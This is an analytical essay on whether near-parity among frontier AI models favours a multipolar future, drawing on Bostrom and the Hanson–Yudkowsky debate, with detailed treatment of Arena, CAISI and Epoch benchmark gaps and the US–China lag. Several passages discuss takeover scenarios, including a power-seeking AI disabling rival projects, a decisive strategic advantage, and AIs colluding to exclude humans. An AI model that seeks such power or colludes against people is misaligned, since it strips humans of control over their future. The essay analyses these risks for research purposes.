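# Near-Parity Among General Frontier AI Models and the Case for a Multipolar Future

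## Two reasons to expect many powerful AI systems

A frontier model is one of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models at a given date. From 2024 on, several developers, some American and some Chinese, built frontier models of similar ability. These models are general, meaning that each can write software, translate, and answer questions about medicine or law. Near-parity means that several developers' best general models differ little in ability, by a stated measure. Near-parity is relevant to an older question, whether very advanced AI will leave one actor or several in charge of the world's future.

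Much of the vocabulary for that question comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) called a takeoff fast if it takes hours, days or weeks, and slow if it takes many years or decades. A decisive strategic advantage is a lead in technology and other resources large enough to achieve complete world domination. Its holder might not use it, but one who does can set up what Bostrom called a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. A singleton could be a democracy, a tyranny or a dominant AI.

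In a unipolar outcome, a single actor, human or AI, ends up able to decide the world's future alone. In a multipolar outcome, several actors keep enough power that none can dictate to the rest. Bostrom warned that the competitive society a multipolar outcome produces might be neither attractive nor long-lasting.

Two different arguments still lead people to expect many powerful AI systems. The older one rests on specialization, in which different AI systems are each best at different things and gain by trading. The newer one rests on near-parity among general frontier models and does not depend on trade.

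### The 2008 debate

The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated the matter in a long series of blog posts in late 2008. Their word "foom" meant a very rapid rise in an AI's abilities. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts.

Yudkowsky expected one system to pull far ahead of the others. He argued that humans have improved their tools and methods for thousands of years, while the brain that does the improving has stayed much the same. An AI that can rewrite its own design could improve that part too. Each improvement would make it better at finding the next one, and above some threshold the process would sustain itself. He compared this to a nuclear chain reaction, in which a multiplication factor of only 1.0006 can double neutron output in a tenth of a second. He thought the argument held equally well whether the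 AI's rise took a week or two years.

Self-improvement does not by itself produce a single winner, because many AIs might improve together and share what they learn. Yudkowsky doubted this, partly because he did not think high-level skill comes in separable pieces. A machine can beat people at chess with only narrow abilities, but to replace a human researcher in biology it would have to form new hypotheses and plan over long periods, and a system able to do that could learn many other jobs too. He thought a specialist AI of that quality was about as likely as a world economy that manufactures only toasters. He also thought that AIs of different designs would find it hard to trade improvements. Two such systems would form different internal concepts of the same apple, so neither could readily use what the other later learned about apples. He therefore expected improvements to tend to stay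 inside the system that made them.

In a comment on one of Hanson's posts, Yudkowsky distinguished three kinds of technological landscape. If the landscape is smooth, no participant takes everything, even if none of them share technology. If it is steep, a participant can pull ahead through compound growth, but only if participants don't share their technology. If it has cliffs, one further discovery can give its owner the option of taking over the world, even if everyone had shared their technology until then. He classed nanotechnology as steep and AI as having cliffs.

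Hanson looked for a small team in history that had improved its own tools until it dominated everyone else, and the closest case he found had failed. In 1962, the computing pioneer Douglas Engelbart proposed using computers to build better tools for building tools. His team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968, but it had lost most of its funding by the early 1970s. Hanson argued that the team failed because most tools need thousands of small insights on top of the few big ones, and small insights accumulate in a large community of builders and users.

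Hanson applied this to AI by distinguishing a system's architecture, its most important and least modular features, from its content, the many small features that a developer can add or copy one at a time. If AIs improve mostly by accumulating content, and developers keep to common standards, the AI industry as a whole might grow very fast, but Hanson found it hard to imagine "one AI project zooming vastly ahead of others". Twenty deep architectural insights that each doubled a system's effectiveness would multiply it by 2²⁰, or about a million, but he guessed that a takeover from a small start would need more than twenty orders of magnitude. Yudkowsky rejected that figure as a description of his view. He had in mind some years of progress up to a critical point, then two to six orders of magnitude from there to nanotechnology, with more growth afterwards.

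Hanson also listed factors that determine how far the best competitor in any field beats the others. Information leaks narrow the gap, and shared standards make the leaks easier to use. The best competitor's lead over the second best also shrinks as the number of competitors grows. None of these factors requires the competitors to make different products. Hanson's side of the debate had therefore already supplied most of the premises for the parity argument, mixed in with the case for specialists and trade.

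### The lag between projects

Bostrom recast the dispute as a comparison between the length of the takeoff and the lag, which is the number of months between the leader and a follower reaching the same level. If the takeoff is much shorter than the lag, the first project finishes before the second begins, while a takeoff much longer than the lag has several projects going through it at the same time.

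Bostrom estimated plausible lags between competing projects from six technology races between the United States and the Soviet Union. The loser trailed by roughly 49 months for the fission bomb, 36 for the fusion bomb, 4 for satellite launches, 1 for human spaceflight, 4 for intercontinental missiles and 60 for missiles carrying several independently aimed warheads. These lags are longer than a fast takeoff and shorter than a slow one. Bostrom concluded that two projects would very probably not undergo a fast takeoff at the same time, that several very probably would undergo a slow one at the same time, and that either outcome was possible in a takeoff of moderate speed.

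The sample is small and consists of large engineering programmes run by states. Bostrom thought big software projects might be a closer analogy, but found it hard to give clear lags for them, because software usually comes out in instalments and rival products often do different things. He also expected some lag to persist however closely the follower watches. If the leader has picked a better approach, a rival may need many months to switch to it.

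The outcome also depends on how close together the projects finish their takeoffs, not just on whether those takeoffs overlap. Bostrom gave an example in which a takeoff lasts twelve months and the leader starts six months ahead. An AI takes nine months to go from human level to the crossover, the point after which the system itself supplies most of the effort to improve it, and three more to reach strong superintelligence. The leader finishes at month 12. The follower, which started at month 6, reaches its crossover only at month 15, and by then the leader has had three months to disable it.

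More generally, let *L* be the lead, *c* the time from human level to crossover, and *s* the time from crossover to strong superintelligence. The leader reaches strong superintelligence at *c* + *s*, and the follower reaches crossover at *L* + *c*, so the leader finishes before the follower's crossover whenever *L* is greater than *s*. The length of the slow early part, *c*, doesn't affect this result, so a takeoff can last for years and still end with one project in command if *s* is shorter than the lead.

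*The polarity problem*, a draft on the same question, adds that a power-seeking AI that arrives first has reason to stop others from gaining similar power, and can probably do so if they have not yet established themselves. In *Superintelligence 7*, an online discussion of Bostrom's chapter hosted by Katja Grace (2014), the AI researcher Paul Christiano agreed that very fast change could give someone a decisive strategic advantage, especially if it took most of the world by surprise. Without such fast change, he saw little reason to treat AI differently from other technologies.

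### The specialization argument and what became of it

According to the specialization argument, there are many useful skills, and each depends on a large amount of particular knowledge. No developer can gather all of it, so each builds systems that are good at some things and buys the rest. Power stays divided because everyone depends on everyone else's products. Yudkowsky described the path for AI that he thought Hanson considered most likely, in which many different AIs trade knowledge and skills and spread the gains through the whole economy. Each AI is at human level or above in its own field, but none is better than a person overall. (Hanson seemed to him to think that software copies of human brains would come first.) Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, developed a related idea into an engineering model called comprehensive AI services. In this model, AI research is a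 set of tasks that developers can automate piece by piece, and the technology then improves itself without a central all-purpose agent. Slides by Drexler (2019), *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, explain that "comprehensive" has the same role in the model's name as "general" has in "artificial general intelligence". Shah (2019), in a summary of *Reframing Superintelligence*, gave translation and medical diagnosis as examples of such services. Drexler's model describes how AI systems fit together, and one company could in principle own every service, so the model points to a multipolar outcome only with a further assumption about ownership.

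General models undermined Drexler's starting claim. OpenAI published its first paper on GPT-2, an early general language model, a month after his report. In the following years, developers found that a single large model trained on very broad text learns many skills at once. Yudkowsky's comparison with the toaster economy has held up well on this point. His expectation that improvements would stay local has held up much less well so far, since several developers reached similar levels within months of one another.

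Hanson's record is mixed too. He dismissed as "pure fantasy" the idea that feeding raw data into the right architecture could produce human-level intelligence, and that dismissal now looks far too strong. But he also said that an AI would have to inherit large parts of what humanity already knows, and training on text written by people is one way to do that. In the same post he observed that new technologies begin in a wide variety of styles and then converge on one. Language models did converge, and nearly all of them use variants of one design, the transformer.

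In *Reframing Superintelligence + LLMs + 4 years*, Drexler judged that his model fits today's reality quite well, even though language models turned out very unlike anything he had anticipated. This is partly right, because a general model can be used in any number of narrow services. But the step about trade still fails. If one developer's model can supply all the services, that developer does not need to buy from a rival, and mutual dependence no longer restrains anyone.

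### The parity argument

What remains is the plain observation that nobody is far ahead. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, reported often hearing a version of the argument built on it, in which other projects are always only slightly less powerful and coalitions check the frontrunner, before he argued that a leader might still win. Set out in full, it has four premises:

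1. Several developers have near-equal models.
2. The models are general and alike, so trade between specialists plays no part.
3. Near-parity lasts through takeoff.
4. Near-equal models keep power divided.

The evidence on Premise 1 consists of measurements, namely test scores and people's votes between two models' answers. These give the gap between models in points on some scale of capability, and with enough dated results, the gap can be converted into a lag in months. Even plentiful data can be incomplete, because outsiders can score only the models that developers let them use.

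Evidence on premise 2 comes from comparing models field by field and from whether customers who pay for the best programming model still need a different one for legal work. If the premise were false, and the leading models had quite different strengths, a multipolar outcome would be no less likely, because the specialization argument would then apply. Premise 2 distinguishes the two arguments, but the conclusion depends on the other three premises. Someone who gave each of those three an 80 per cent chance, given the ones before it, would give the conclusion about a 51 per cent chance.

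There can be no direct evidence for premise 3 before a takeoff happens. The indirect evidence comes from past technology races, studies of how followers copy leaders, and models of growth like Bostrom's. Bostrom compared imitation to the shelter a cyclist gets from the riders in front, which helps a follower only until it drops too far back. A report by the research organization RAND describes how a leader could also pull away through a "decisive economic advantage", in which AI capabilities, their use in the real economy and the reinvestment of the proceeds reinforce one another, so that the gap between leader and followers keeps widening. Today's rankings show where such a process would start, but not whether it will occur.

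Premise 4 needs evidence about war, law and money, and a tie on a capability test may be weak evidence for it. Sotala (2016) argued in *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff* that where attack is easier than defence, a fairly small edge in one crucial skill, such as biological warfare, might be enough for a decisive advantage, provided the attacker could rebuild afterwards. Christiano's comments in Grace's discussion suggest that such an advantage would be harder to gain. He calculated that a project with a billion-dollar budget would still be smaller than the world's militaries even after a thousandfold rise in productivity, and he thought an economically dominant firm was more likely to have its assets seized than to seize other people's.

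Bostrom expected governments to try to nationalize any project on their territory that they believed to be close to takeoff. Seizing these projects would protect the world from the firms running them, but it could also put several near-equal models under one owner, so the number of leading developers is a poor guide to the number of independent powers.

A balance of power among AIs also does not guarantee people a share of that power. Yudkowsky pointed out to Hanson that it is much easier to argue that AIs will not race ahead of each other than to argue that AIs as a group will not race ahead of humanity. He thought they would easily agree to exclude people. Hanson answered that AIs would need property rights and similar institutions to keep the peace among themselves, and could not easily destroy humans without endangering those institutions.

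## How the gap between two models is measured

The first premise of the parity argument is that several developers have near-equal models. Whether this is true depends on how one measures the gap between them. Many of the figures in the debate come from three scales. Arena scores are based on people's votes, while the scales from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the research organization Epoch AI are based on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks with a rule for scoring the answers.

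All three scales use the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which turns any number into a probability. An x of 0 gives a probability of one half, and large values of x give probabilities close to 1. The odds are the probability of success divided by the probability of failure, so an 80 per cent chance is odds of 4. Adding a fixed amount to x always multiplies the odds by a fixed factor.

### Arena scores

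Arena, which opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, is a free website where visitors compare models. A visitor types any question, reads answers from two anonymous models, and votes for the better one or declares a tie. The site then reveals the models' names. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) reported in *Chatbot Arena* that about 90,000 people had cast some 240,000 votes by January 2024, and that the votes agreed well with the judgements of expert raters.

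A plain count of wins would overrate a model that had faced weak opponents, so the site fits a Bradley–Terry model, a standard way of ranking players from contests between pairs. This method gives each AI model a coefficient *ξ* and assumes that model A beats model B with probability σ(*ξ*_A − *ξ*_B). The site uses the coefficients that make the recorded votes most likely. The method can rank two models that never faced each other, as long as a chain of other contests connects them. The site then rescales the coefficients to resemble chess ratings, so that a 400-point lead means 10-to-1 odds of winning. A model that leads by *d* points has an expected win rate of 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)).

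Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives the scores for March 2026. The best American model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, had 1,503 points, and the best Chinese model, Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, had 1,464. With a 39-point lead, the American model's odds of winning were 10^(39/400), or about 1.25 to 1. Leaving ties aside, voters would therefore prefer it in about 56 per cent of contests (1.25/2.25).

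Stanford HAI also expressed this lead as 2.7 per cent, which is 39 divided by 1,464. The percentage means very little, because the zero of the scale is arbitrary. The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding the same number to every model's score changes no predicted vote. If the site had set all its scores 1,000 points lower, the two models would have had 503 and 464 points, and the lead would have been 8.4 per cent, but the win rate would still have been 56 per cent.

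A 56 per cent win rate means that people slightly preferred one model's answers to the questions they chose to ask. If both models answer most everyday questions correctly, the votes will often depend on tone and layout, and a large difference on hard problems may hardly affect the score.

### Item response theory at CAISI

CAISI, which is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, tests AI models for the US government. It uses an approach based on item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates students' ability and the difficulty of exam questions at the same time. CAISI treats AI models as the students and benchmark tasks as the questions.

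In May 2026 CAISI (2026) published an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. V4 is an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download its parameters and run it. The input was a table of results for 35 models on 16 benchmarks, covering cyber security, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. CAISI assumed that each model has an ability *θ* and each task a difficulty *δ*, and that the model solves the task with probability

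p = σ(*θ* − *δ*).

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty solves it half the time. The calculation finds the ability score for each model and the difficulty of each task that best reproduce the table of results, giving equal weight to each of the five fields. On CAISI's scale, a 400-point increase multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten, according to its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). The Arena uses the same convention for the odds of beating another model, so a CAISI gap and an Arena gap of the same size don't mean the same thing.

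OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 scored 800. This 460-point gap means that GPT-5.5's odds of success on any given task are about 14 times V4's, since 10^(460/400) is about 14. Each score has a 95 per cent margin of error of 28 points. If the two errors are independent, the 95 per cent range for the ratio is about 11 to 18.

The practical effect of the gap depends on how difficult the task is. Where V4 succeeds 10 per cent of the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed 61 per cent of the time. Where V4 succeeds 50 per cent of the time, GPT-5.5 should reach 93 per cent, and where V4 succeeds 90 per cent of the time, GPT-5.5 should reach 99. Averaging over tasks of mixed difficulty therefore makes the gap look much smaller. If half the tasks on a benchmark were ones V4 solves 10 per cent of the time and half were ones it solves 90 per cent of the time, V4 would average 50 per cent and GPT-5.5 about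 80 per cent. Calculated from those averages, GPT-5.5's odds of success would be four times V4's, although they are fourteen times V4's on every task.

CAISI concluded that V4 was about eight months behind the American frontier, because it performed much like GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier. DeepSeek's own results put V4 level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only about two months old. The disagreement comes mainly from the choice of tests. These are CAISI's scores on the nine benchmarks it ran for V4:

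| Benchmark | Tasks | Access | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking challenges | Public | 71% | 32% |
| PortBench | Rewriting programs in another language | Private | 78% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract puzzles | Semi-private | 79% | 46% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing faults in real software | Public | 81% | 74% |
| FrontierScience | Science problems | Public | 79% | 74% |
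| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | Public | 96% | 90% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | School competition mathematics | Public | 100% | 97% |
| PUMaC 2024 | School competition mathematics | Public | 96% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 | School competition mathematics | Public | 99% | 96% |

V4 is within seven percentage points of GPT-5.5 on six of the nine benchmarks, and someone who looked only at those six would think the models nearly equal. The gaps on the other three are 33 to 39 points, and none of those three appeared in DeepSeek's technical report.

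CAISI's choice of benchmarks is less open to bias than DeepSeek's, because CAISI committed to its set before seeing the results, while DeepSeek could pick tests on which its model did well. But CAISI is a US government body comparing American products with Chinese ones, it built two of the three decisive tests, and outsiders cannot inspect PortBench. It also estimated V4's result on the hacking challenges from a subset of the tasks. If the eight-month lag depended on those three tests alone, it would deserve some suspicion, but Epoch AI's scale provides a partly independent check.

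### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) grew out of a method that Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) devised in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* to compare models across several years. A single benchmark can distinguish models only for a short time, because early models score close to zero on it and later ones get nearly everything right. Developers also rarely run all their models on the same tests. Ho and colleagues joined 38 benchmarks into one scale by using models that had taken several of them. If one model took tests X and Y, its two results help show how much harder Y is than X, so a model that took only Y can be compared with one that took only X.

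The current index combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI. The input is each model's overall score on each benchmark, whereas CAISI works with individual tasks. In the current method, Epoch AI estimates an ability *C* for each model and two numbers for each benchmark, a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*, so that

expected score = σ(*α*(*C* − *D*)).

The slope measures how sharply a benchmark separates models of similar ability. Epoch AI illustrates this with two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4. ARC-AGI, an earlier set of abstract puzzles, has a slope of 0.21, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, has a slope of 0.08. To raise its expected score from 20 to 80 per cent, a model needs about 13 more ECI points for ARC-AGI and about 35 more for WeirdML.

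Each model gets an ability score with a 90 per cent interval. The scale's zero and the size of a point are arbitrary, so Epoch AI sets Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A model is included only if at least four of its benchmark results lie between 10 and 90 per cent, the range in which a benchmark is informative.

In Epoch AI's data, GPT-5.5 has 158.7 points and DeepSeek V4 Pro has 149.2, a gap of about 9.4. Unlike CAISI's 460-point gap, this one can't be converted into a single odds ratio, because the slopes differ between benchmarks. It corresponds to about sevenfold odds on ARC-AGI and twofold odds on WeirdML. People usually convert ECI gaps into time to make them easier to understand.

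### From a gap to a lag

If the frontier gains *r* points a year, a model *g* points behind lags it by *g*/*r* years. Epoch AI found that the ECI frontier has gained 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. When DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026, the frontier's trend line was at about 160.2, or 10.9 points above V4. Dividing 10.9 by 14 gives V4 a lag of 0.78 years, or a little over nine months.

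This estimate is close to CAISI's eight months, though the two scales share some benchmarks, so they are not fully independent. Even if the trend line is exactly right, the ends of V4's 90 per cent interval, 147.5 and 151.2, correspond to lags of roughly eleven months and seven and a half months. The conversion from points to months also depends heavily on the speed of progress. Before reasoning models, the frontier gained only 6 points a year, and at that rate the same 10.9-point gap would be a lag of nearly two years.

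The trend line is useful because models come out at intervals, so a follower's score seldom exactly matches an earlier leader's. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 (2026) compared three ways to measure the lag. Counting from the last leading model that scored below the follower overstates the lag, and counting from the first that scored above it understates the lag. The third method uses a fitted line. For V4, the leading model just below was OpenAI's o3-pro, from June 2025, and the one just above was GPT-5, from August 2025. The lag is therefore between 8.5 and 10.5 months, and the trend-line figure falls within that range.

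All of these are backward-looking lags, which measure how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level. The forward-looking lag is the time until the follower reaches the leader's current level. For a gap of *g* points, the backward-looking lag is *g* divided by the leader's rate of progress, and the forward-looking lag is *g* divided by the follower's. The two are equal if both models improve at the same steady rate. If the follower improves more slowly, the forward-looking lag is longer.

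Anyone can calculate a backward-looking lag on the day a model comes out, but a forward-looking lag is a forecast until the follower matches the leader. GPT-5 reached 150 points in August 2025. In Epoch AI's data, the first Chinese model to match it was Z.ai's GLM-5.1 in April 2026, so the forward-looking lag in August 2025 turned out to be eight months. The lead *L* in Bostrom's takeoff example is a forward-looking lag.

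The two lags can look contradictory when quoted together. The Chinese developer Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026. Using a preliminary ECI score, scaling01 calculated that the model was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind the American frontier. Epoch AI's later score is somewhat higher but falls between the same two American models, so the range still holds. But scaling01 also forecast that Chinese models would take about 11 months (roughly 9 to 14) to match Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced in April.

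Part of the difference comes from the starting date of each measurement. A follower's backward-looking lag is smallest on the day it releases a model, then grows by a month every month until its next release. The figure of about five months describes the Chinese frontier on such a release day, while the 11 months start from a day when the leader had just moved ahead. By comparing the two countries' trend lines, scaling01 avoided both extremes and put the backward-looking lag at 6.1 months. The forecast is less certain than any of the backward-looking figures, partly because it uses an ECI score for Mythos Preview converted from Anthropic's own version of the index.

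### Sources of error

The choice of scale can change the measured gap more than the statistical margins do. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 beat the best American models on Arena's tests of front-end coding (building the visible part of websites), so it had no lag on that scale. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a weighted average of benchmarks, scaling01 found a lag of 1.2 to 1.6 months, compared with about five months on the ECI. More than half of the Intelligence Index's weight goes to short coding problems and tasks in which a model acts as an agent, so a model strong in those areas will rank higher there than on a broader scale.

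A saturated test, on which every strong model scores close to 100 per cent, can make unequal models look equal. On CAISI's three mathematics benchmarks, both GPT-5.5 and V4 scored 96 per cent or more. OTIS-AIME-2025 has 30 problems, so the difference between 100 and 97 per cent is about one problem. Mistakes in a test can keep even a perfect model below 100 per cent. Tests that are too hard also cause problems. Ho and colleagues think their method overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks because few models have done well on them yet.

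**Public and private benchmarks.** Once benchmark questions are public, they can end up in a model's training data, and developers can tune a model to that style of question. One can estimate the effect by measuring the time between when a closed model, which users can reach only through a company's service, first passes a given score and when an open-weight model first does so. Across 17 benchmarks, open-weight models in 2026 were roughly 4 to 6 months behind on public tests and 8 to 10 months behind on private ones. Counting only Chinese open-weight models gives nearly the same result from mid-2024 on.

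The longer figure is probably more accurate, but it has errors too. Testers often run open-weight models through outside hosting companies to keep private questions secret, and a badly configured host can lower a model's scores. OpenAI has also had access to part of FrontierMath, a private mathematics benchmark, and that access may have raised the closed models' scores. Both errors would make the lag on private benchmarks look too long. But developers also train on tasks that resemble private benchmarks, so the lag in everyday work could be even longer.

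**Tuning to the Arena.** *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some developers could test many versions of a model privately on the Arena and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing its Llama 4 models. Picking the highest of several noisy scores inflates the result even if the versions are identical. To demonstrate this, Singh and colleagues submitted the same model twice under different names. The two copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, a difference of 38 points, which is almost exactly the gap between the best American and Chinese models in March 2026.

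These four scores had margins of roughly 20 to 30 points, so chance could explain much of the spread. The margin shrinks as a model gets more votes, and would be about 8 points with 8,000 votes, the average per model in Chiang and colleagues' data. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain a 39-point gap between two heavily tested models, but selection and tuning could.

Developers can also train on data from the Arena. When Singh and colleagues trained versions of one model with different shares of Arena data, raising the share from zero to 70 per cent increased the win rate on a test of Arena-style questions from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent, while performance on other tasks improved little. Many of the researchers worked for Cohere, whose own models compete on the Arena, but the experiments measured the effects directly.

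The same model can score differently depending on its instructions, the software around it and how much text it may produce. When CAISI tested GLM-5.2, a later Z.ai model, it used the developer's prompt for the mathematics benchmarks. Without it, scores were 5 to 10 per cent lower, a larger difference than that between GPT-5.5 and V4 on any of the three mathematics tests. CAISI reduces the problem by giving all models the same tools and budgets. It also runs open-weight models on its own servers after checking that it can reproduce some of the developer's published results. The ECI is more vulnerable to this problem because many of its scores come from outside sources that tested different models in different ways.

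Item response theory was designed for exams with many students and a modest number of questions. In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) point out that AI testing instead has few models and far more questions, and that the models' abilities may be skewed or clustered. The margins of error in published scores may therefore be too narrow. Sometimes there are also few tasks. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by British and American government testers, Kimi K3's overall cyber score depends on one benchmark of 41 tasks, so its margin of error is wider than those of the other models.

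Both benchmark scales are also based on the assumption that a single number can describe a model's ability. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialized model may have a low ECI score despite being very capable in its own field, so a gap on the index does not show that the leader is ahead at everything.

Rankings mostly cover models that developers have made available, and date them from their release. Anthropic's staff had a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. Counting from that date would add about six weeks to any lag measured against it, unless the trailing developers hold their own models back for just as long.

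## The record of convergence from 2023 to 2026

In early 2023 OpenAI was well ahead of everyone else. Its best model had an Arena score of 1,322 and Google's best had 1,117, according to Stanford HAI, so voters would have preferred the OpenAI model in about 76 per cent of contests. OpenAI also led on benchmarks. It released GPT-4 in March 2023, and no model scored higher on the ECI until Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus at the end of February 2024. That is the longest run at the top of the index so far, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

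### How OpenAI's lead shrank

In the 2025 edition of the AI Index, the top four models on the Arena spanned about 97 points, which gives the first an expected win rate of 64 per cent against the fourth. By March 2026 the top four developers were within 22 points of one another, with Anthropic at 1,503, xAI at 1,495, Google at 1,494 and OpenAI at 1,481. That gap gives Anthropic an expected win rate of only 53 per cent against OpenAI.

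The gap on the ECI also narrowed, but later and less evenly. The table below shows how many points other developers trailed the leader by, based on each developer's best score up to a given date in Epoch AI's data.

| Date | Leader | Second | Third | Fourth | Eighth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| End of 2023 | OpenAI | 5.1 | 8.2 | 9.2 | 13.6 |
| End of 2024 | OpenAI | 7.5 | 8.4 | 9.6 | 13.7 |
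| End of 2025 | OpenAI | 2.0 | 5.1 | 8.2 | 11.1 |
| 13 August 2026 | Anthropic | 0.8 | 5.2 | 5.4 | 7.3 |

OpenAI's lead over the second developer grew during 2024 because OpenAI was first to release reasoning models. At the end of that year, its o1 model had 142.7 points and the best Google model had 135.2. Most of the convergence came in 2025 and 2026, after other companies had built their own reasoning models.

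The gap between developers narrowed more when measured in time than in points. At the end of 2023 the frontier was gaining about 6 points a year, so a developer 13.6 points back was more than two years behind. At the later rate of 14 points a year, the eighth developer in August 2026, Meta, was about six months behind. These figures are rough because most of the leading models' scores have margins of error of 2 or 3 points either way, and the 2023 scores are even less certain. An error of that size could easily reverse the order of the top two in August 2026, but it could not explain why the eighth developer was so much closer than before.

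The leading companies are closer on the Arena than on the ECI. In March 2026, 22 Arena points separated Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI, while their best ECI scores ranged from 152.1 for xAI's Grok 4.20 to 158.6 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro, a lag of about five and a half months. OpenAI ranked last of the four on the Arena but first on the ECI. Many Arena questions are easy for all of these models, so the Arena figures alone would overstate the convergence.

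Although its rivals were close behind, OpenAI had the model with the highest ECI score on all but 39 days between September 2024 and June 2026. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro led for 16 days in the spring of 2025 and its Gemini 3 Pro for 23 days that autumn. Both times, OpenAI regained the lead by releasing a better model. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 then took the lead in June 2026.

### Developers that fell back

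Because lags grow between releases, each company's position swings widely. The next table gives the extremes for eight developers up to February 2026, in months behind a trend line through the frontier models' ECI scores since April 2024. (This line rises by 15 points a year, slightly faster than Epoch AI's.)

| Developer | Smallest lag | Largest lag |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 1.6 months ahead (December 2024) | 5.7 (September 2024) |
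| Google DeepMind | 0.6 months ahead (May 2024) | 7.2 (May 2024) |
| xAI | 1.0 (July 2025) | 11.5 (April 2025) |
| Anthropic | 1.2 (February 2025) | 7.1 (February 2025) |
| DeepSeek | 1.8 (January 2025) | 11.9 (December 2024) |
| Alibaba | 3.3 (July 2025) | 10.0 (April 2025) |
| Mistral | 4.6 (July 2024) | 17.8 (February 2026) |
| Meta | 5.0 (July 2024) | 19.5 (February 2026) |

Several developers went from far behind the line to close to it with a single release. Anthropic's lag fell from 7.1 months to 1.2 when it released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025. Even OpenAI was nearly six months behind the line just before it released its first reasoning models.

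Meta and Mistral, by contrast, lagged most at the end of the period. In July 2024 Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model, was only one ECI point behind the leader. Its successor, Llama 4 Maverick, was more than 11 points behind in April 2025, and Meta released nothing better for a year. In March 2026 Meta's best Arena score was 1,335, which was 168 points below Anthropic's.

Meta then recovered quickly. Its Muse Spark model, released in April 2026, scored 152.6 ECI points, a level the frontier trend line had reached about six months earlier. The French company Mistral has not made a similar recovery. Its Medium 3.5 model, also released in April 2026, was about 15 months behind the trend line. Epoch AI's data include no Mistral model released between June 2025 and April 2026, so the company's true lag in February 2026 may have been shorter than 17.8 months.

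The group of near-equal developers therefore changes over time. One large company fell behind the frontier for more than a year and then caught up, while another is still well behind. For the parity argument, the number of companies near the frontier at any one time matters more than which ones they are, and that number has grown.

### DeepSeek-R1

Chinese developers were further behind in 2023 than most of OpenAI's American rivals. DeepSeek's release of R1, an open-weight reasoning model, on 20 January 2025 changed many people's view of them. R1 was nearly as good as OpenAI's o1 at roughly a thirtieth of the cost. Investors began to doubt that AI companies needed such expensive hardware, and American technology shares temporarily lost more than a trillion dollars.

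In February 2025, R1 had 1,400 Arena points and o1 had 1,405. At those scores, o1 would win 50.7 per cent of contests, which is practically a tie. The ECI gap was larger. R1 had 139.7 points and o1 had 142.7, and their 90 per cent intervals just fail to overlap. By the trend line, R1 was a little over two months behind the frontier when it was released.

R1 also scored higher than every model Google or Anthropic had released by then. DeepSeek was second only to OpenAI on the index for five weeks, until Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet. No Chinese developer in Epoch AI's data has been as close to the frontier since.

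### The Chinese lag after R1

Epoch AI calculated that Chinese models were on average seven months behind American ones from 2023 to December 2025, with the lag ranging from four to 14 months. For each day, it measured how long ago the leading American model had an ECI score no higher than that of the best Chinese model, treating scores within one point as equal. The 14-month maximum is the time from GPT-4's release to May 2024, when a Chinese model first surpassed it. The four-month minimum appears to be the time between the releases of o1-mini, the last leading American model to score below R1, and R1 itself. Counting from the last American model that scored lower overstates the lag, so the true average is probably somewhat less than seven months.

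Measuring how long Chinese developers took to match each of a series of American records can show whether the lag is shrinking, which a three-year average can't. These forward-looking lags are calculated from the ECI scores that Epoch AI published in September 2026.

| American model | Released | First Chinese model to match it | Delay in months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Qwen2.5-72B (Alibaba) | 18 |
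| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | DeepSeek-V3 | 6 |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | DeepSeek-R1 | 4 |
| o1 | December 2024 | Qwen3-235B Thinking (Alibaba) | 7 |
| o3 | April 2025 | Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot AI) | 9 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | GLM-5.1 (Z.ai) | 8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | Qwen3.7-Max (Alibaba) | 6 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | 7 |
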